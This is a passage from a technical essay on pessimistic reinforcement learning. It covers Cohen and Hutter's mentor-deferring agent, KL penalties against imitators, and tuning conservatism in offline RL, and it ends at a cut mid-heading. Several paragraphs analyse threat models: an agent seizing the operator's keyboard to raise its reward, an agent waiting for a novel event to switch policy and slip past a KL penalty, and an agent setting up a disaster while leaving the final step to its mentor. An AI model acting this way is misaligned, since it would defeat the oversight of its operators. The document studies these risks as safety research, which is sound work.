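The fourth step also uses the agent's beliefs about how the mentor behaves. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. It defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own pessimistic value plus a random positive number, or if its best pessimistic value is zero. Since the agent does not assume the worst when it estimates the mentor's reward, the mentor may get to try actions that the agent's own pessimism rules out.

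Some outside help of this kind is necessary. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. If it avoids an untried action, it may miss the high reward, but if it tests the action, it may be stuck with the low reward permanently.

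### An example with three world-models

Suppose the agent can take a familiar action or one that nobody has tried. Its three world-models make the same predictions about the familiar action but different predictions about the new one. The ruinous model predicts that taking the new action even once will permanently end all reward.

| World-model | Weight | Value of familiar action | Value of new action |
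|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 80% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Moderate | 15% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Ruinous | 5% | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent that averaged over its beliefs would value the new action at 0.825 and take it. At a pessimism level of 50%, Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps only the favourable model and also takes the new action. At 90%, it adds the moderate model, which lowers the new action's worst-case value to 0.7, still above the familiar action's 0.6. At 95% and above, it must also include the ruinous model, so the new action's worst-case value drops to 0 and the agent takes the familiar action. This has the same effect as subtracting 0.825 from the new action's average value and nothing from the familiar one's, though the agent never subtracts an explicit penalty.

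Repeating the familiar action will never change this choice, because all three models predict the same rewards for it. Their weights therefore stay at 80%, 15% and 5%.

The mentor can lead the agent to take the new action. Suppose the agent is sure its mentor would take the new action, and the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If the agent draws the favourable model, the mentor's value is 0.3 higher than the agent's, so the agent defers with probability 15%. The probability is 5% with the moderate model and zero with the ruinous one. Overall, the agent defers about 13% of the time. Once the mentor has taken the new action and received a reward, the ruinous model drops out and the agent starts taking that action by itself. But if the agent is sure its mentor would always take the familiar action, it never defers and never finds out what the new action does.

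### What Cohen and Hutter proved

Their results depend on three main assumptions. The true environment must be one of the agent's world-models, the mentor's actual policy must be one of its models of the mentor, and the rewards the agent actually receives must stay above some fixed positive number. The third assumption ensures that the agent's best pessimistic value is zero only finitely often.

The first result concerns performance. With probability 1,

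$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big[V_{\mu}^{\pi_{\text{pess}}}(h_t)-V_{\mu}^{\pi_m}(h_t)\Big]\ \ge\ 0$$

where μ is the true environment, π_m is the mentor's policy and h_t is the history up to time t. In other words, the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, apart from a gap that shrinks to zero. The second result is that the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero, again with probability 1. Both hold at any pessimism level strictly between 0% and 100%.

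Protection against ruin has to come from the third result, because the first only compares the two policies from whatever situation the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that under guarantees of this type, an agent that has already ruined everything counts as a success, since no agent could do better from there.

That result concerns unprecedented events. An event E can be anything that an action might bring about, such as a blackout across a whole city. Cohen and Hutter prove that

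$$\Pr\big[\text{the agent's own action is never the first to cause }E\big]\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\text{pessimism level}}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Here μ_E is a copy of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Its starting weight is w(μ_E). The agent's list of models must include μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and by requiring that some program can recognise E within similar limits. Nobody has to know how to write the program that recognises E.

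The proof works like the example, where the ruinous model corresponds to the doomed twin. Until E happens, the true environment and its twin make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. If the pessimism level is high enough, the agent will probably always keep the twin among its models. Any policy that is about to cause E then has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent will follow another policy if one has a positive pessimistic value, and will otherwise defer.

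The required pessimism level can be extremely high. Suppose the twin starts with a weight of one in a million, and the designers accept a 1% chance that the agent will be the first to cause E. The formula then requires a pessimism level of 99.999999%. A common way to set the starting weights is to halve a model's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. Under this scheme, a weight of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits, which is far too few to describe a realistic world.

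Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first and using the resulting beliefs as the starting weights. By then, the true environment might have a large weight. This would remove most of the burden of describing the world, but not that of describing E, because observations made before E don't change the ratio of the true environment's weight to its twin's.

### No guarantee of outdoing the mentor

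The proof holds whether or not E is bad. E could be the first success at something no mentor can do, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never cause that either.

The agent can still outperform a mentor who chooses badly among familiar actions. In Cohen and Hutter's example, heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time at any pessimism level. Because the mentor already chooses heads regularly, this resembles the way offline methods combine good pieces of recorded behaviour.

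The coin example also shows a limit of the safety result. An observer who sees too many heads will eventually become 99% certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. This would rarely happen if the mentor made all the choices. At a very high pessimism level, the theorem implies that the mentor probably makes the choice that convinces the observer, but the agent's earlier choices supplied most of the evidence. The guarantee covers only the action that completes an event, so an agent can take the steps that lead up to a disaster and leave the last one to its mentor.

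For more complex environments, Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument that the agent would outperform people. They say humans "very often" fail to notice and exploit a pattern that is 99% likely to be real, so a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to exploit many of those patterns. That is plausible, but the calculation above uses a pessimism level of 99.999999%. At that level, the agent could rely only on patterns that are almost certain to be real, and people probably miss far fewer of those.

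A moderate level of pessimism might still prevent some important disasters. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent whose operator types in its rewards. The agent may consider two explanations, that its reward depends on the operator's satisfaction or that it depends on the numbers typed. If the second is right, seizing the keyboard would increase its reward. But a pessimistic agent that keeps both explanations will expect little reward from seizing it, because the first explanation predicts low reward when the operator is dissatisfied. The agent only has to be pessimistic enough to keep the first explanation. Cohen and Hutter present this as a motivation for their approach and do not claim to have settled the matter.

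Cohen presented his paper with Hutter on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, in February 2020. He wrote that he wasn't sure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety. He was almost certain that a more pessimistic agent would be less likely to exceed human performance, although he had not tried to prove it. Such an agent would also need more observations before it began to act on its own.

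Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field, replied that the basic idea was underrated. He thought an AI system that avoids drastic actions in new situations would in some sense be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. But he saw the same weakness in it as in penalties on large changes to an agent's surroundings. He doubted that a method with no information about what people value could be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. He noted that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer.

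Taken literally, the second theorem rules that out, since the probability of deferring tends to zero at every level below 100%. But Cohen and Hutter prove nothing about how long this takes. An agent that defers almost constantly for a thousand years and then gradually stops would satisfy the theorem, so Shah's concern still applies over any practical lifetime.

Later work has improved the speed guarantee but not removed the gap. The agent in Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, averages over its beliefs instead of planning for the worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes it could receive −L, a very large loss. Once it has received good rewards for a long time, it expects that unfamiliar situations could improve its rewards only slightly but could lose it a lot. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or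 below, and at random times, which become less frequent.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps at which this agent does noticeably worse than the best of its mentors grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps so far. However, to be sure that the agent won't be the first to cause E, the designers have to double L for every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises E. Doubling L also doubles the paper's upper limit on how often the agent defers for safety. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't achieve outcomes that require superhuman performance beyond the mentors' reach. They suggest that more adventurous mentors might help, if someone could verify that those mentors were safe.

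### Three ways to reduce the cost

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen describes a version of the agent that is closer to ordinary machine learning. An adversary builds a world-model that gives the agent as little reward as possible while still fitting past observations almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside that model. Allowing the adversary a worse fit makes the agent more pessimistic. If the adversary can find a plausible way for every action to end badly, the agent can't act. Cohen gives three main replies to this problem.

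He first proposes more training data. If the records show that a course of action has turned out well, the adversary can no longer predict that it ends in disaster. This works for anything people already do, and could make a pessimistic agent competent at a wide range of ordinary tasks, but it doesn't help with actions that nobody has taken. In the three-model example, a million more records of the familiar action would not help, but one successful use of the new action would be enough. Someone has to take the risk of trying it first, and if the action is beyond human ability, no human mentor can.

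Another option is to be pessimistic only about selected questions. Cohen suggests that an agent could assume the worst about whether it is currently lying, but take a neutral view of whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. The training data would need to contain lies that always led to minimal reward. The adversary could then choose a model in which every lie is punished, including subtle ones that no human would detect, because this model fits the data as well as one in which only detected lies are punished.

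Selective pessimism can work well when people can measure the harm. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give their agent a reward to maximise and a separate cost to keep within a budget. The agent explores optimistically to gain reward but is pessimistic about cost. Before each action, it cautiously estimates the further cost it would incur if it took the action and then switched to a safe backup policy. If that estimate plus the cost so far would exceed the budget, it switches to the backup policy immediately. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its budget in every training episode and still converges on the best policy the budget allows. They also tested the method on real hardware. But they assume that the agent has a safe backup policy from the start and that its designers know how abruptly the environment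 can change. Most importantly, someone must have defined the cost, whereas Cohen and Hutter's result was valuable because it needed no such definition.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ambitious version. The system checks each proposed action for a single property, harm, whose meaning can be uncertain. It considers different theories of the world and, to be safe, relies on the one that predicts the most harm, adjusted for how plausible that theory is. In one form, it multiplies each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm under that theory, and uses the harm estimate of the theory with the highest product. With enough independent data, this estimate will be at least as high as the true probability of harm.

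Suppose the new action in the earlier example has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under the favourable model, 1% under the moderate model and 100% under the ruinous one. The products are 0.0008, 0.0015 and 0.05, so the check uses the ruinous model and blocks the action. An agent with this check no longer loses reward because of irrelevant doubts, such as the one about ferries, but it still does when the doubt is about harm itself, as it often is with powerful untested actions. Bengio and colleagues also leave how to produce data about harm for future work.

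Cohen's last reply is that if pessimism hampers the agent too much, the failure will be "graceful" and not catastrophic. An idle agent has done nothing irreversible, and its owner can try again. This is an advantage over a system that fails by causing a disaster. But this advantage depends on inaction being safe and on what the owner does next.

Inaction isn't always safe. If a vehicle stops making decisions on a motorway, somebody has to take over at once. The problem grows if society relies on many such systems. In the comments on Cohen's 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano listed as an open problem whether waiting is safe if all the well-behaved systems stop at the same time.

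The owner's response matters more, because an idle agent earns nothing and the pessimism level is an obvious thing to change. In the three-model example, lowering it from 95% to 94% makes the agent drop the ruinous model and take the new action, which has a 5% chance of ending all reward. The owner would see a useless agent become productive, with no sign of what the extra point had protected against. If the owner responds to a graceful failure this way, the failure has only delayed the risk that the agent was designed to avoid.

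The delay has some value because the owner could use it to find out which model was holding the agent back and gather evidence about it safely. But nothing in Cohen's argument ensures that the owner will do this, and an owner who is losing money or falling behind a rival has a reason not to.

### Staying close to an imitator

The doomed twin protects people because it is a model that matches the truth until something new happens and then departs from it. Cohen and colleagues (2024) show that models of this type can also make a KL penalty ineffective when its reference policy is a learned imitation of trusted people.

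An imitator that reasons carefully has to consider that people might behave as usual until some event E and entirely differently afterwards. It can't rule this out from its records before E happens. The simpler the different behaviour is to describe, the more probability the imitator has to give it, and a policy of maximising reward has a short description. An agent that seeks reward can therefore wait for a simple new event and then switch to such a policy.

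The KL penalty for the switch is small. Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to models in which people would switch in exactly this way. The agent's total divergence from the imitator is then at most the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, however long the agent continues. If the real people would never act like this, the agent's divergence from them is infinite, but the penalty measures only its divergence from the imitator.

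More training data barely helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that it makes simple unprecedented events rarer only extremely slowly. Their proof covers an idealised imitator with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't directly apply to present-day language models.

They propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model gives actions a, b and c probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The pessimistic imitator uses 60%, 30% and 0%. These add up to 90%, so the imitator asks the demonstrator for help the remaining 10% of the time.

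If the correct model is in the set, the imitator never overstates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action. A KL limit measured from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues show how large the set must be to keep the correct model in it permanently with any desired probability.

The drawback is that the agent may be unable to proceed in new situations. If one plausible model assigns probability 1 to the demonstrator choosing a and another assigns probability 1 to b, the lowest probability that any model assigns to each action is zero. Every policy then has an infinite KL penalty, so none is permitted, and the agent can only stop or ask for help. Cohen and colleagues recommend having human demonstrators available and describe the continuing need for oversight as a possible "significant drawback". They say they have no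 route to top performance, only to results that are decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

They also cite a theorem showing that the imitator's requests for help become rarer. The cubed probability of a request, summed over all time steps, is finite, so the probability must tend to zero, but the number of requests can still grow without limit. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

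Christiano and Cohen disagreed in 2021 about how many requests to expect in practice. Christiano argued that the number could grow in proportion to 1 divided by the correct model's starting weight, so a weight of one in a million would mean about a million requests. Cohen agreed about the worst case but called it "preposterous" as a description of the real world. He expected ordinary observations to eliminate wrong models quickly, so that the number would at first grow only with the logarithm of that ratio, giving around 20 requests. Neither had a proof for realistic cases, and nobody has yet built an efficient version of the imitator that could settle the question. In his doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), Cohen notes that both the agent and the imitator need faster ways to estimate uncertainty.

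Even an agent that rarely asks for help needs a capable mentor to be available when it does. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, notes that providing one can be expensive or impractical at scale, and studies agents that abstain from acting when they have no mentor. His algorithm learns only where it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic, which in practice limits it to situations not too far from those it already knows.

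## Why the penalty weight is hard to set

Designers using Cohen and Hutter's approach have to choose a pessimism level, and engineers using practical offline methods have to choose a penalty weight, before the agent has taken any live actions. In the two-action example, the agent switched from B to A at λ ≈ 0.31, but the log contained no evidence of which side of that value was better.

### What fixed data can't show

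In ordinary machine learning, engineers set numbers like the penalty weight by validation. They hide some labelled examples, train several versions of a model and keep the version that predicts the hidden labels best. This doesn't carry over to offline reinforcement learning, where it is hard to check a policy's performance without running it (*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, 2023). Hidden records have the same gaps as the rest of the data. If a hospital gave a drug to only four of its 10,000 patients and engineers hid a fifth of the records, the hidden part would usually include at most one of those four.

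To choose the right penalty weight, an engineer needs to know where the estimates fail and by how much, but someone who knew that could correct the estimates instead. In *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) make a similar point about evaluation. If someone found a more accurate way to judge policies than the one used in training, engineers should train with it, and they would again have no more accurate way to judge the resulting policies.

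Some improvement is still possible. An engineer comparing a few finished policies can spend more computation on each than a training method can, because the training method has to judge a policy that keeps changing. The engineer also only needs to rank the policies, which is easier than predicting their exact scores.

### Judging a policy without running it

Off-policy evaluation uses recorded data to estimate how much reward a new policy would earn. Importance sampling, a standard method, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce. It works badly for long tasks. If the policy that produced the data picks between two actions at random and the new policy always picks the first, only one recorded run in 1,024 matches the new policy for ten steps, and about one in a million matches it for twenty. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for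 Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the variance of these estimates grows exponentially with the length of the task.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids this by training a new Q-function for each finished policy. For every recorded step, it adds the recorded reward to the discounted estimate for the action the policy would take next. It fits the Q-function to these sums, repeats the process many times, and then averages the Q-values at the recorded starting states. The policy stays fixed throughout, so this training doesn't steer it towards overestimated actions. But the Q-function must still extrapolate whenever the policy would take an action missing from the data. Policies trained with a weak penalty do this most often, so their scores are the least reliable. Someone also has to choose the settings for fitted Q-evaluation itself, such as the size of the network.

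*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found in large experiments that offline methods are sensitive to their settings, but that offline rankings can still be reliable if researchers carefully choose the learning method and how to estimate Q-values.

Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022) directly tested the choice of penalty weight in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*. Their method estimates a range of plausible values for each action, then uses the mean minus a weight times the standard deviation. They tried weights of 0.5, 2, 3 and 5 on D4RL data for the three simulated robots and picked the best weight for each dataset by live performance. They then checked, on six of the datasets, whether fitted Q-evaluation would have ranked the four weights the same way as live performance did. D4RL's "full-replay" datasets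 cover a policy's whole training history, from random behaviour to expert.

| Dataset | Best weight in live tests | Best weight by offline estimate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| HalfCheetah, full-replay | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Walker2d, medium | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Walker2d, full-replay | 2 | 3 | 0.8 |

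A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical. With four weights, 0.8 means two neighbours have swapped places. A random order would reach 0.8 or more one time in six, so luck is unlikely to explain why all six results did.

Using the offline estimate to choose the weight led to the wrong choice twice, and both times the penalty was too strict. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the mistake lowered the score only slightly, from 74.3 to 72.4. On Walker2d's full-replay data, it lowered the score from 107.8 to 89.3, which is still more than twice the 39.8 scored by the policy that produced the data.

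Jeong and colleagues left Hopper and all random and expert data out of this check. They had already learned from live tests that Hopper needed a larger set of networks. Other evidence is less encouraging. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, compared several ways of choosing policies offline and found that choosing at random can be competitive when an engineer can run only a few live tests.

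### How much the score depends on the weight

*UNIQ*, the 2026 method for tuning conservatism, includes a plain penalty. It trains several value networks and subtracts κ times their disagreement from the estimated value of each state, so κ is a penalty weight. *UNIQ* reports the following scores for four values of κ on four datasets.

| Dataset | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
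| HalfCheetah, medium | 44.7 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 44.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 45.4 | 47.7 | 54.9 | 50.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 58.1 | 47.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 |
| Walker2d, medium | 82.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 69.8 |

The penalty weight κ hardly matters for HalfCheetah. For Hopper, raising κ from 0 to 1 adds about 10 points to the score on one dataset but removes 44 on the other, medium-replay. Each score comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little. The drop on medium-replay is probably real, since it appears at both κ = 1 and κ = 2.

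Performance under Jeong and colleagues' method also changes little over some ranges of the penalty weight and sharply over others. Where the offline estimate erred, moving from 0.5 to 2 lowered performance by 1.9 points on one dataset, and moving from 2 to 3 lowered it by 18.5 on another. Across their 18 datasets, the best weight varied tenfold, from 0.5 to 5.

Some methods are less sensitive. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies a constant that controls how its method compresses uncertainty estimates. The average score over four tasks was 80.0 at a value of 0.5, 82.1 at 1.5 and 81.2 at 2.5. The method uses the same default settings for every task. However, it also learns from live experience, which could make up for a poor setting.

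Good defaults may help purely offline methods too. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that settings, the amount of tuning and even the random seed affect scores and the ranking of methods, but it also derived default settings that transfer across datasets. Researchers still tune the weight for each task. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a conservative method and searches 56 combinations of seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10, and eight values of a second setting.

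Published scores for conservative Q-learning (CQL) vary widely, which suggests how much such details can matter. For Hopper's medium data, Jeong and colleagues list a score of 79.2 and *UNIQ* lists 59.1. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, rewrote the method's code and got 7.6. On expert data for the three robots, their version averaged 2.4, while Lyu and colleagues had reported 100.4. The penalty weight is only one possible reason, along with differences in code, other settings and dataset versions. But an engineer who picks CQL for a published score can't count on reproducing it.

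### Counting the live tests

Most of these published scores come from live tuning. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most researchers train a policy with a set of hyperparameters for a fixed number of steps, then run it to see how well it performs. Many then report the result for the best settings. Jeong and colleagues say they did this too.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov argue that researchers should at least count these tests. They define the online evaluation budget as the number of policies an engineer runs live before choosing one. For each budget, they calculate the expected score of the best policy tested if the engineer picks policies at random. If three policies would score 10, 50 and 90, the expected best score is 50 with one test, about 77 with two and 90 with all three.

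They applied this to other researchers' published results for Hopper. The table shows raw rewards for imitation, CQL and two other offline methods, CRR and BREMEN. The last column gives the best result over all the settings tried, with the number of settings in brackets.

| Method | 1 test | 2 tests | 4 tests | 8 tests | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1,794 | 2,057 | – | – | 2,179 (3) |
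| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 (30) |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 (12) |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,148 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 (12) |

CQL needs more than four tests to overtake imitation, though it is 30% better in the last column. With a single test, CQL earns only 63% of what its best setting would earn, and imitation does slightly better. CRR and BREMEN also swap places between four and eight tests.

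The comparison favours CQL in one respect, because the researchers tried 30 settings for it and only three for imitation. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore ran their own tests in simulated energy management, finance and industrial control, with the same number of settings for each method. Imitation again competed well with CQL when only a few policies could be tried. So a hospital that can try only one new policy might gain nothing from a pessimistic method, even if that method would do much better with the right weight.

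Jackson and colleagues make the accounting stricter. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov count each policy as one test, however many times the engineer has to run it to measure its average score. Jackson and colleagues count individual runs, or episodes, and their procedure works as follows:

1. Train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from a fixed range, and record the scores of many episodes for each.
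2. Draw 8 of the 20 policies.
3. Let a simple selection program, called a bandit, choose which of the eight to test next. Each test reveals the score of one episode. The bandit prefers policies with a high average so far, but adds a bonus for policies it has tested little.
4. After each test, note the true average score of the policy that the bandit currently rates highest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a total of 500 times and average the results for each number of tests.

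The range of settings has to be the same for every dataset. Researchers often use a different range for each task, and Jackson and colleagues argue that this amounts to proposing a different method for each task.

A comparison of ten methods on nine datasets found none that was best on all of them. ReBRAC, which penalises departures from recorded actions both in the Q-values and in the policy, came first on five datasets for at least one number of tests. Implicit Q-learning did so on four. On the datasets that don't involve walking or running robots, methods that rely on a learned model of the environment, including MOPO, never ranked above sixth and never beat imitation, with few tests or many. The papers that introduced these methods had tested them only on walking and running robots.

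A wider choice of settings does not always require more tests. Jackson and colleagues built a method, TD3-AWR, by replacing ReBRAC's plain imitation term with one that favours recorded actions that turned out well. It has more settings to search than ReBRAC, yet it beat ReBRAC at every testing budget on six of the nine datasets. On some datasets, such as HalfCheetah's mixed medium and expert data, it was ahead after only a few tests.

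More tests can make the choice worse at first. Some of the ReBRAC policies trained on Hopper's medium data had a lower average score than the best ones but a higher maximum, and Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. Suppose one steady policy always scores 100, and seven erratic ones each score 110 half the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 75. An engineer who picks at random has a one in eight chance of choosing the steady policy. An engineer who tests each policy once and takes the highest scorer will choose the steady one only if all seven erratic policies score 40, a one in 128 chance. The engineer would have to test the policies repeatedly to find that the steady one is better on average.

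Tuning on live tests defeats the purpose of offline learning, which is to avoid running policies of unknown quality. A failed test in a simulator wastes a little computing time, but in a hospital or a chemical plant it can hurt people or destroy equipment. The engineer also can't leave out the riskiest candidates, because the search is meant to find how weak the penalty can safely be. And if hundreds of live episodes are acceptable, the agent might as well learn from them directly.

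### Letting the user set the weight

Swazinna and colleagues at Siemens let the operator choose the weight after training. Their method, LION, trains a single policy network that takes a number between 0 and 1 as an extra input. During training, the program draws this number at random and uses it as the weight on predicted reward. The remaining weight goes to a penalty for departing from the original policy. At 0, the policy copies the original one. At 0.2, the penalty counts four times as much as the reward, and at 1 it doesn't count at all. Most of the numbers drawn are close to 0 or 1, because the network needs the most training at the extremes.

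Swazinna and colleagues simulated an operator on an industrial control task who starts the dial at 0, turns it up in small steps, and goes back to the previous setting when performance falls. For comparison, they applied the same strategy to MOPO, with a separate policy for each penalty weight, starting from a strict penalty. Returns are negative, and higher is better.

| Source of the data | Final setting of the dial | Return with LION | Return with MOPO |
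|---|---|---|---|
| Bad policy, 40% random actions | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 |
| Mediocre policy, no random actions | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 |
| Optimised policy, 60% random actions | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 |

With MOPO, policies trained separately at neighbouring weights often behaved very differently, so performance soon dropped and the operator stopped either at the starting weight or one step below it. LION's performance usually rose to a single peak and then declined, because one network had learned all the settings together. At the best setting, LION matched or beat the best earlier method on 13 of 16 datasets.

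LION still needs live feedback, so the problem remains circular. But its tests start from familiar behaviour and become riskier only gradually, whereas an ordinary search runs cautious and reckless policies in any order. This helps if trouble first shows up as a small drop in performance, but not if one step too far breaks a machine or the damage appears weeks later.

### Varying the pessimism by state

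Another idea is to use the data to set how cautious the agent should be in each state. *UNIQ* does this by modifying implicit Q-learning. In implicit Q-learning, a setting called the expectile (τ) controls how much the estimate of a state's value leans towards the better recorded actions, so a lower τ is more pessimistic. At τ = 0.5 the estimate is a plain average, and at 0.9 it weights results above the estimate nine times as heavily as those below it.

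Ordinary implicit Q-learning uses the same τ everywhere. *UNIQ* calculates one for each state:

$$u(s)=\frac{\sigma(s)}{\hat q},\qquad \tau(s)=\tau_{\min}+\frac{\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min}}{1+e^{5(u(s)-1)}}$$

Here σ is the disagreement among the value networks in state s. The method judges how large σ is by comparing it with q̂. To set q̂, it holds out a fifth of the data, measures the error of the value estimates on each held-out record, and takes the level that 90% of these errors stay below. The value of τ is limited to between 0.5 and 0.9. It is about 0.87 when σ is half of q̂, 0.7 when σ equals q̂, and close to 0.5 when σ is twice q̂.

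*UNIQ* averaged 85.2 on nine datasets, against 81.6 for implicit Q-learning. It scored higher on all nine, by 0.1 to 8.1 points. Heavier methods still did better, with ReBRAC at 89.7 and EDAC, which can train dozens of Q-functions, at 92.9.

It is less clear that the state-dependent τ produced this gain. With κ held at 1, a version with a fixed τ averaged 49.0 on the four datasets in the earlier table, and the adaptive version averaged 48.0. Adapting τ raised scores on the medium data for Hopper and Walker2d but lowered the score on Hopper's medium-replay data by 18 points. These results also come from single training runs.

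The method also keeps the penalty weight. It subtracts κ times the disagreement, with κ = 0 for two of the nine datasets and 0.5 for the other seven. *UNIQ* describes choosing these values using held-out data, without live tests. But the rewards in held-out data are those the behaviour policy earned, so using them to judge a new policy is off-policy evaluation again.

The benefit of choosing κ by task is also doubtful. *UNIQ* reports an average of 59.4 on the four datasets when κ is chosen by task, compared with 57.7 when κ = 0 everywhere. However, for the three datasets that are supposed to use κ = 0.5, the 59.4 average includes the scores that the earlier table lists under κ = 1. With the scores listed under κ = 0.5, the average would be about 57.5, no better than with κ = 0 everywhere.

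The statistical guarantee behind q̂ is also limited. About 90% of new records from the same source will have errors below q̂, but this rate is an average over records and may not hold in a particular state. The guarantee also doesn't cover states that a new policy reaches by acting differently. In addition, the method assumes that its networks disagree where the data are thin. If they all make the same mistake in an unfamiliar state, the agent will treat that state as well known.

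### An argument about rare harms

People who use live tuning, off-policy evaluation or the operator's dial judge a penalty weight mainly by the reward it brings, so they overlook harms that the reward leaves out. A further argument, which none of these papers tests directly, is that engineers who choose the best-scoring weight give no credit for preventing a harm that is too rare to show up in their tests, even if the reward includes it.

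An agent might average 80 points per episode with a strict penalty weight and 82 with a weaker one, not counting accidents. With the weaker weight, one episode in 10,000 ends in an accident that costs 50,000 points. These accidents lower the average by 5 points to 77, so the strict weight is better. But an engineer who tests the weaker weight for 500 episodes has only a 5% chance of seeing an accident. Otherwise, the engineer will choose the weaker weight. The engineer would need to run about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident.

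Tuning for reward often favours a substantial penalty. In Jeong and colleagues' experiments, the best weight was 3 or 5 on 12 of the 18 datasets, and the lowest value, 0.5, was best on only two. A similar method without the penalty failed to learn anything useful on 11 of the 18. In *UNIQ*'s tests, the best Hopper score on medium data came at κ = 1. When overestimation is a serious problem, an engineer who cares only about reward will still choose a strong penalty, and any protection it gives against rare harms requires no sacrifice of reward.

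When the penalty weight is chosen to earn the most reward, the amount of protection it gives is accidental. For HalfCheetah, the best weight was 0.5 with medium data and 5 with expert data. The weight differed tenfold because the data differed, even though the robot and its possible accidents were the same. There is no reason to expect the weight that earns the most reward to be the one that best prevents accidents.

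Some evidence suggests that average scores can hide differences in risk. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026), a study of ways to adjust a finished policy, one setting had little effect on the average return but a clearer effect on the worst outcomes. Those outcomes were common enough to appear in ordinary tests, though, so this is only indirect evidence about accidents that happen once in 10,000 episodes.

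Engineers can partly address the difficulty of setting the penalty weight by judging each candidate weight on its worst results instead of its average. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes an aggressive treatment that is best for most patients but harms a few. Many people would accept slightly worse results for the majority to avoid that harm. Rigter also warns that planning for the worst case can sacrifice performance almost everywhere to guard against something very unlikely. Choosing by the worst results also requires that the bad cases appear in the tests. Engineers can sometimes build situations that provoke them, but only for harms they have thought of.

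The operator of a system like LION can also stop relaxing the penalty when the behaviour looks strange, even if performance is still rising. This gives some weight to dangers that the reward leaves out, provided the operator is willing to give up the extra performance.

The argument also assumes that a stricter penalty would prevent the harm. That is plausible if the harm comes from actions that are rare in the data, but if it comes from something the behaviour policy did routinely, a stricter penalty only makes the agent copy it more closely.

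## How online fine-tuning removes conservatism

An agent that can act in its real environment can test doubtful actions instead of just assigning them lower values. Many engineers therefore use offline-to-online fine-tuning, in which they train the agent on recorded data, usually with a pessimism penalty, and then let it keep learning from live experience. The common penalties don't fade by themselves as new data come in, so engineers have to decide when to weaken them. Keeping the penalty often limits how good the agent becomes, but removing it carelessly can destroy what the agent learned offline.

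### Why performance falls at first

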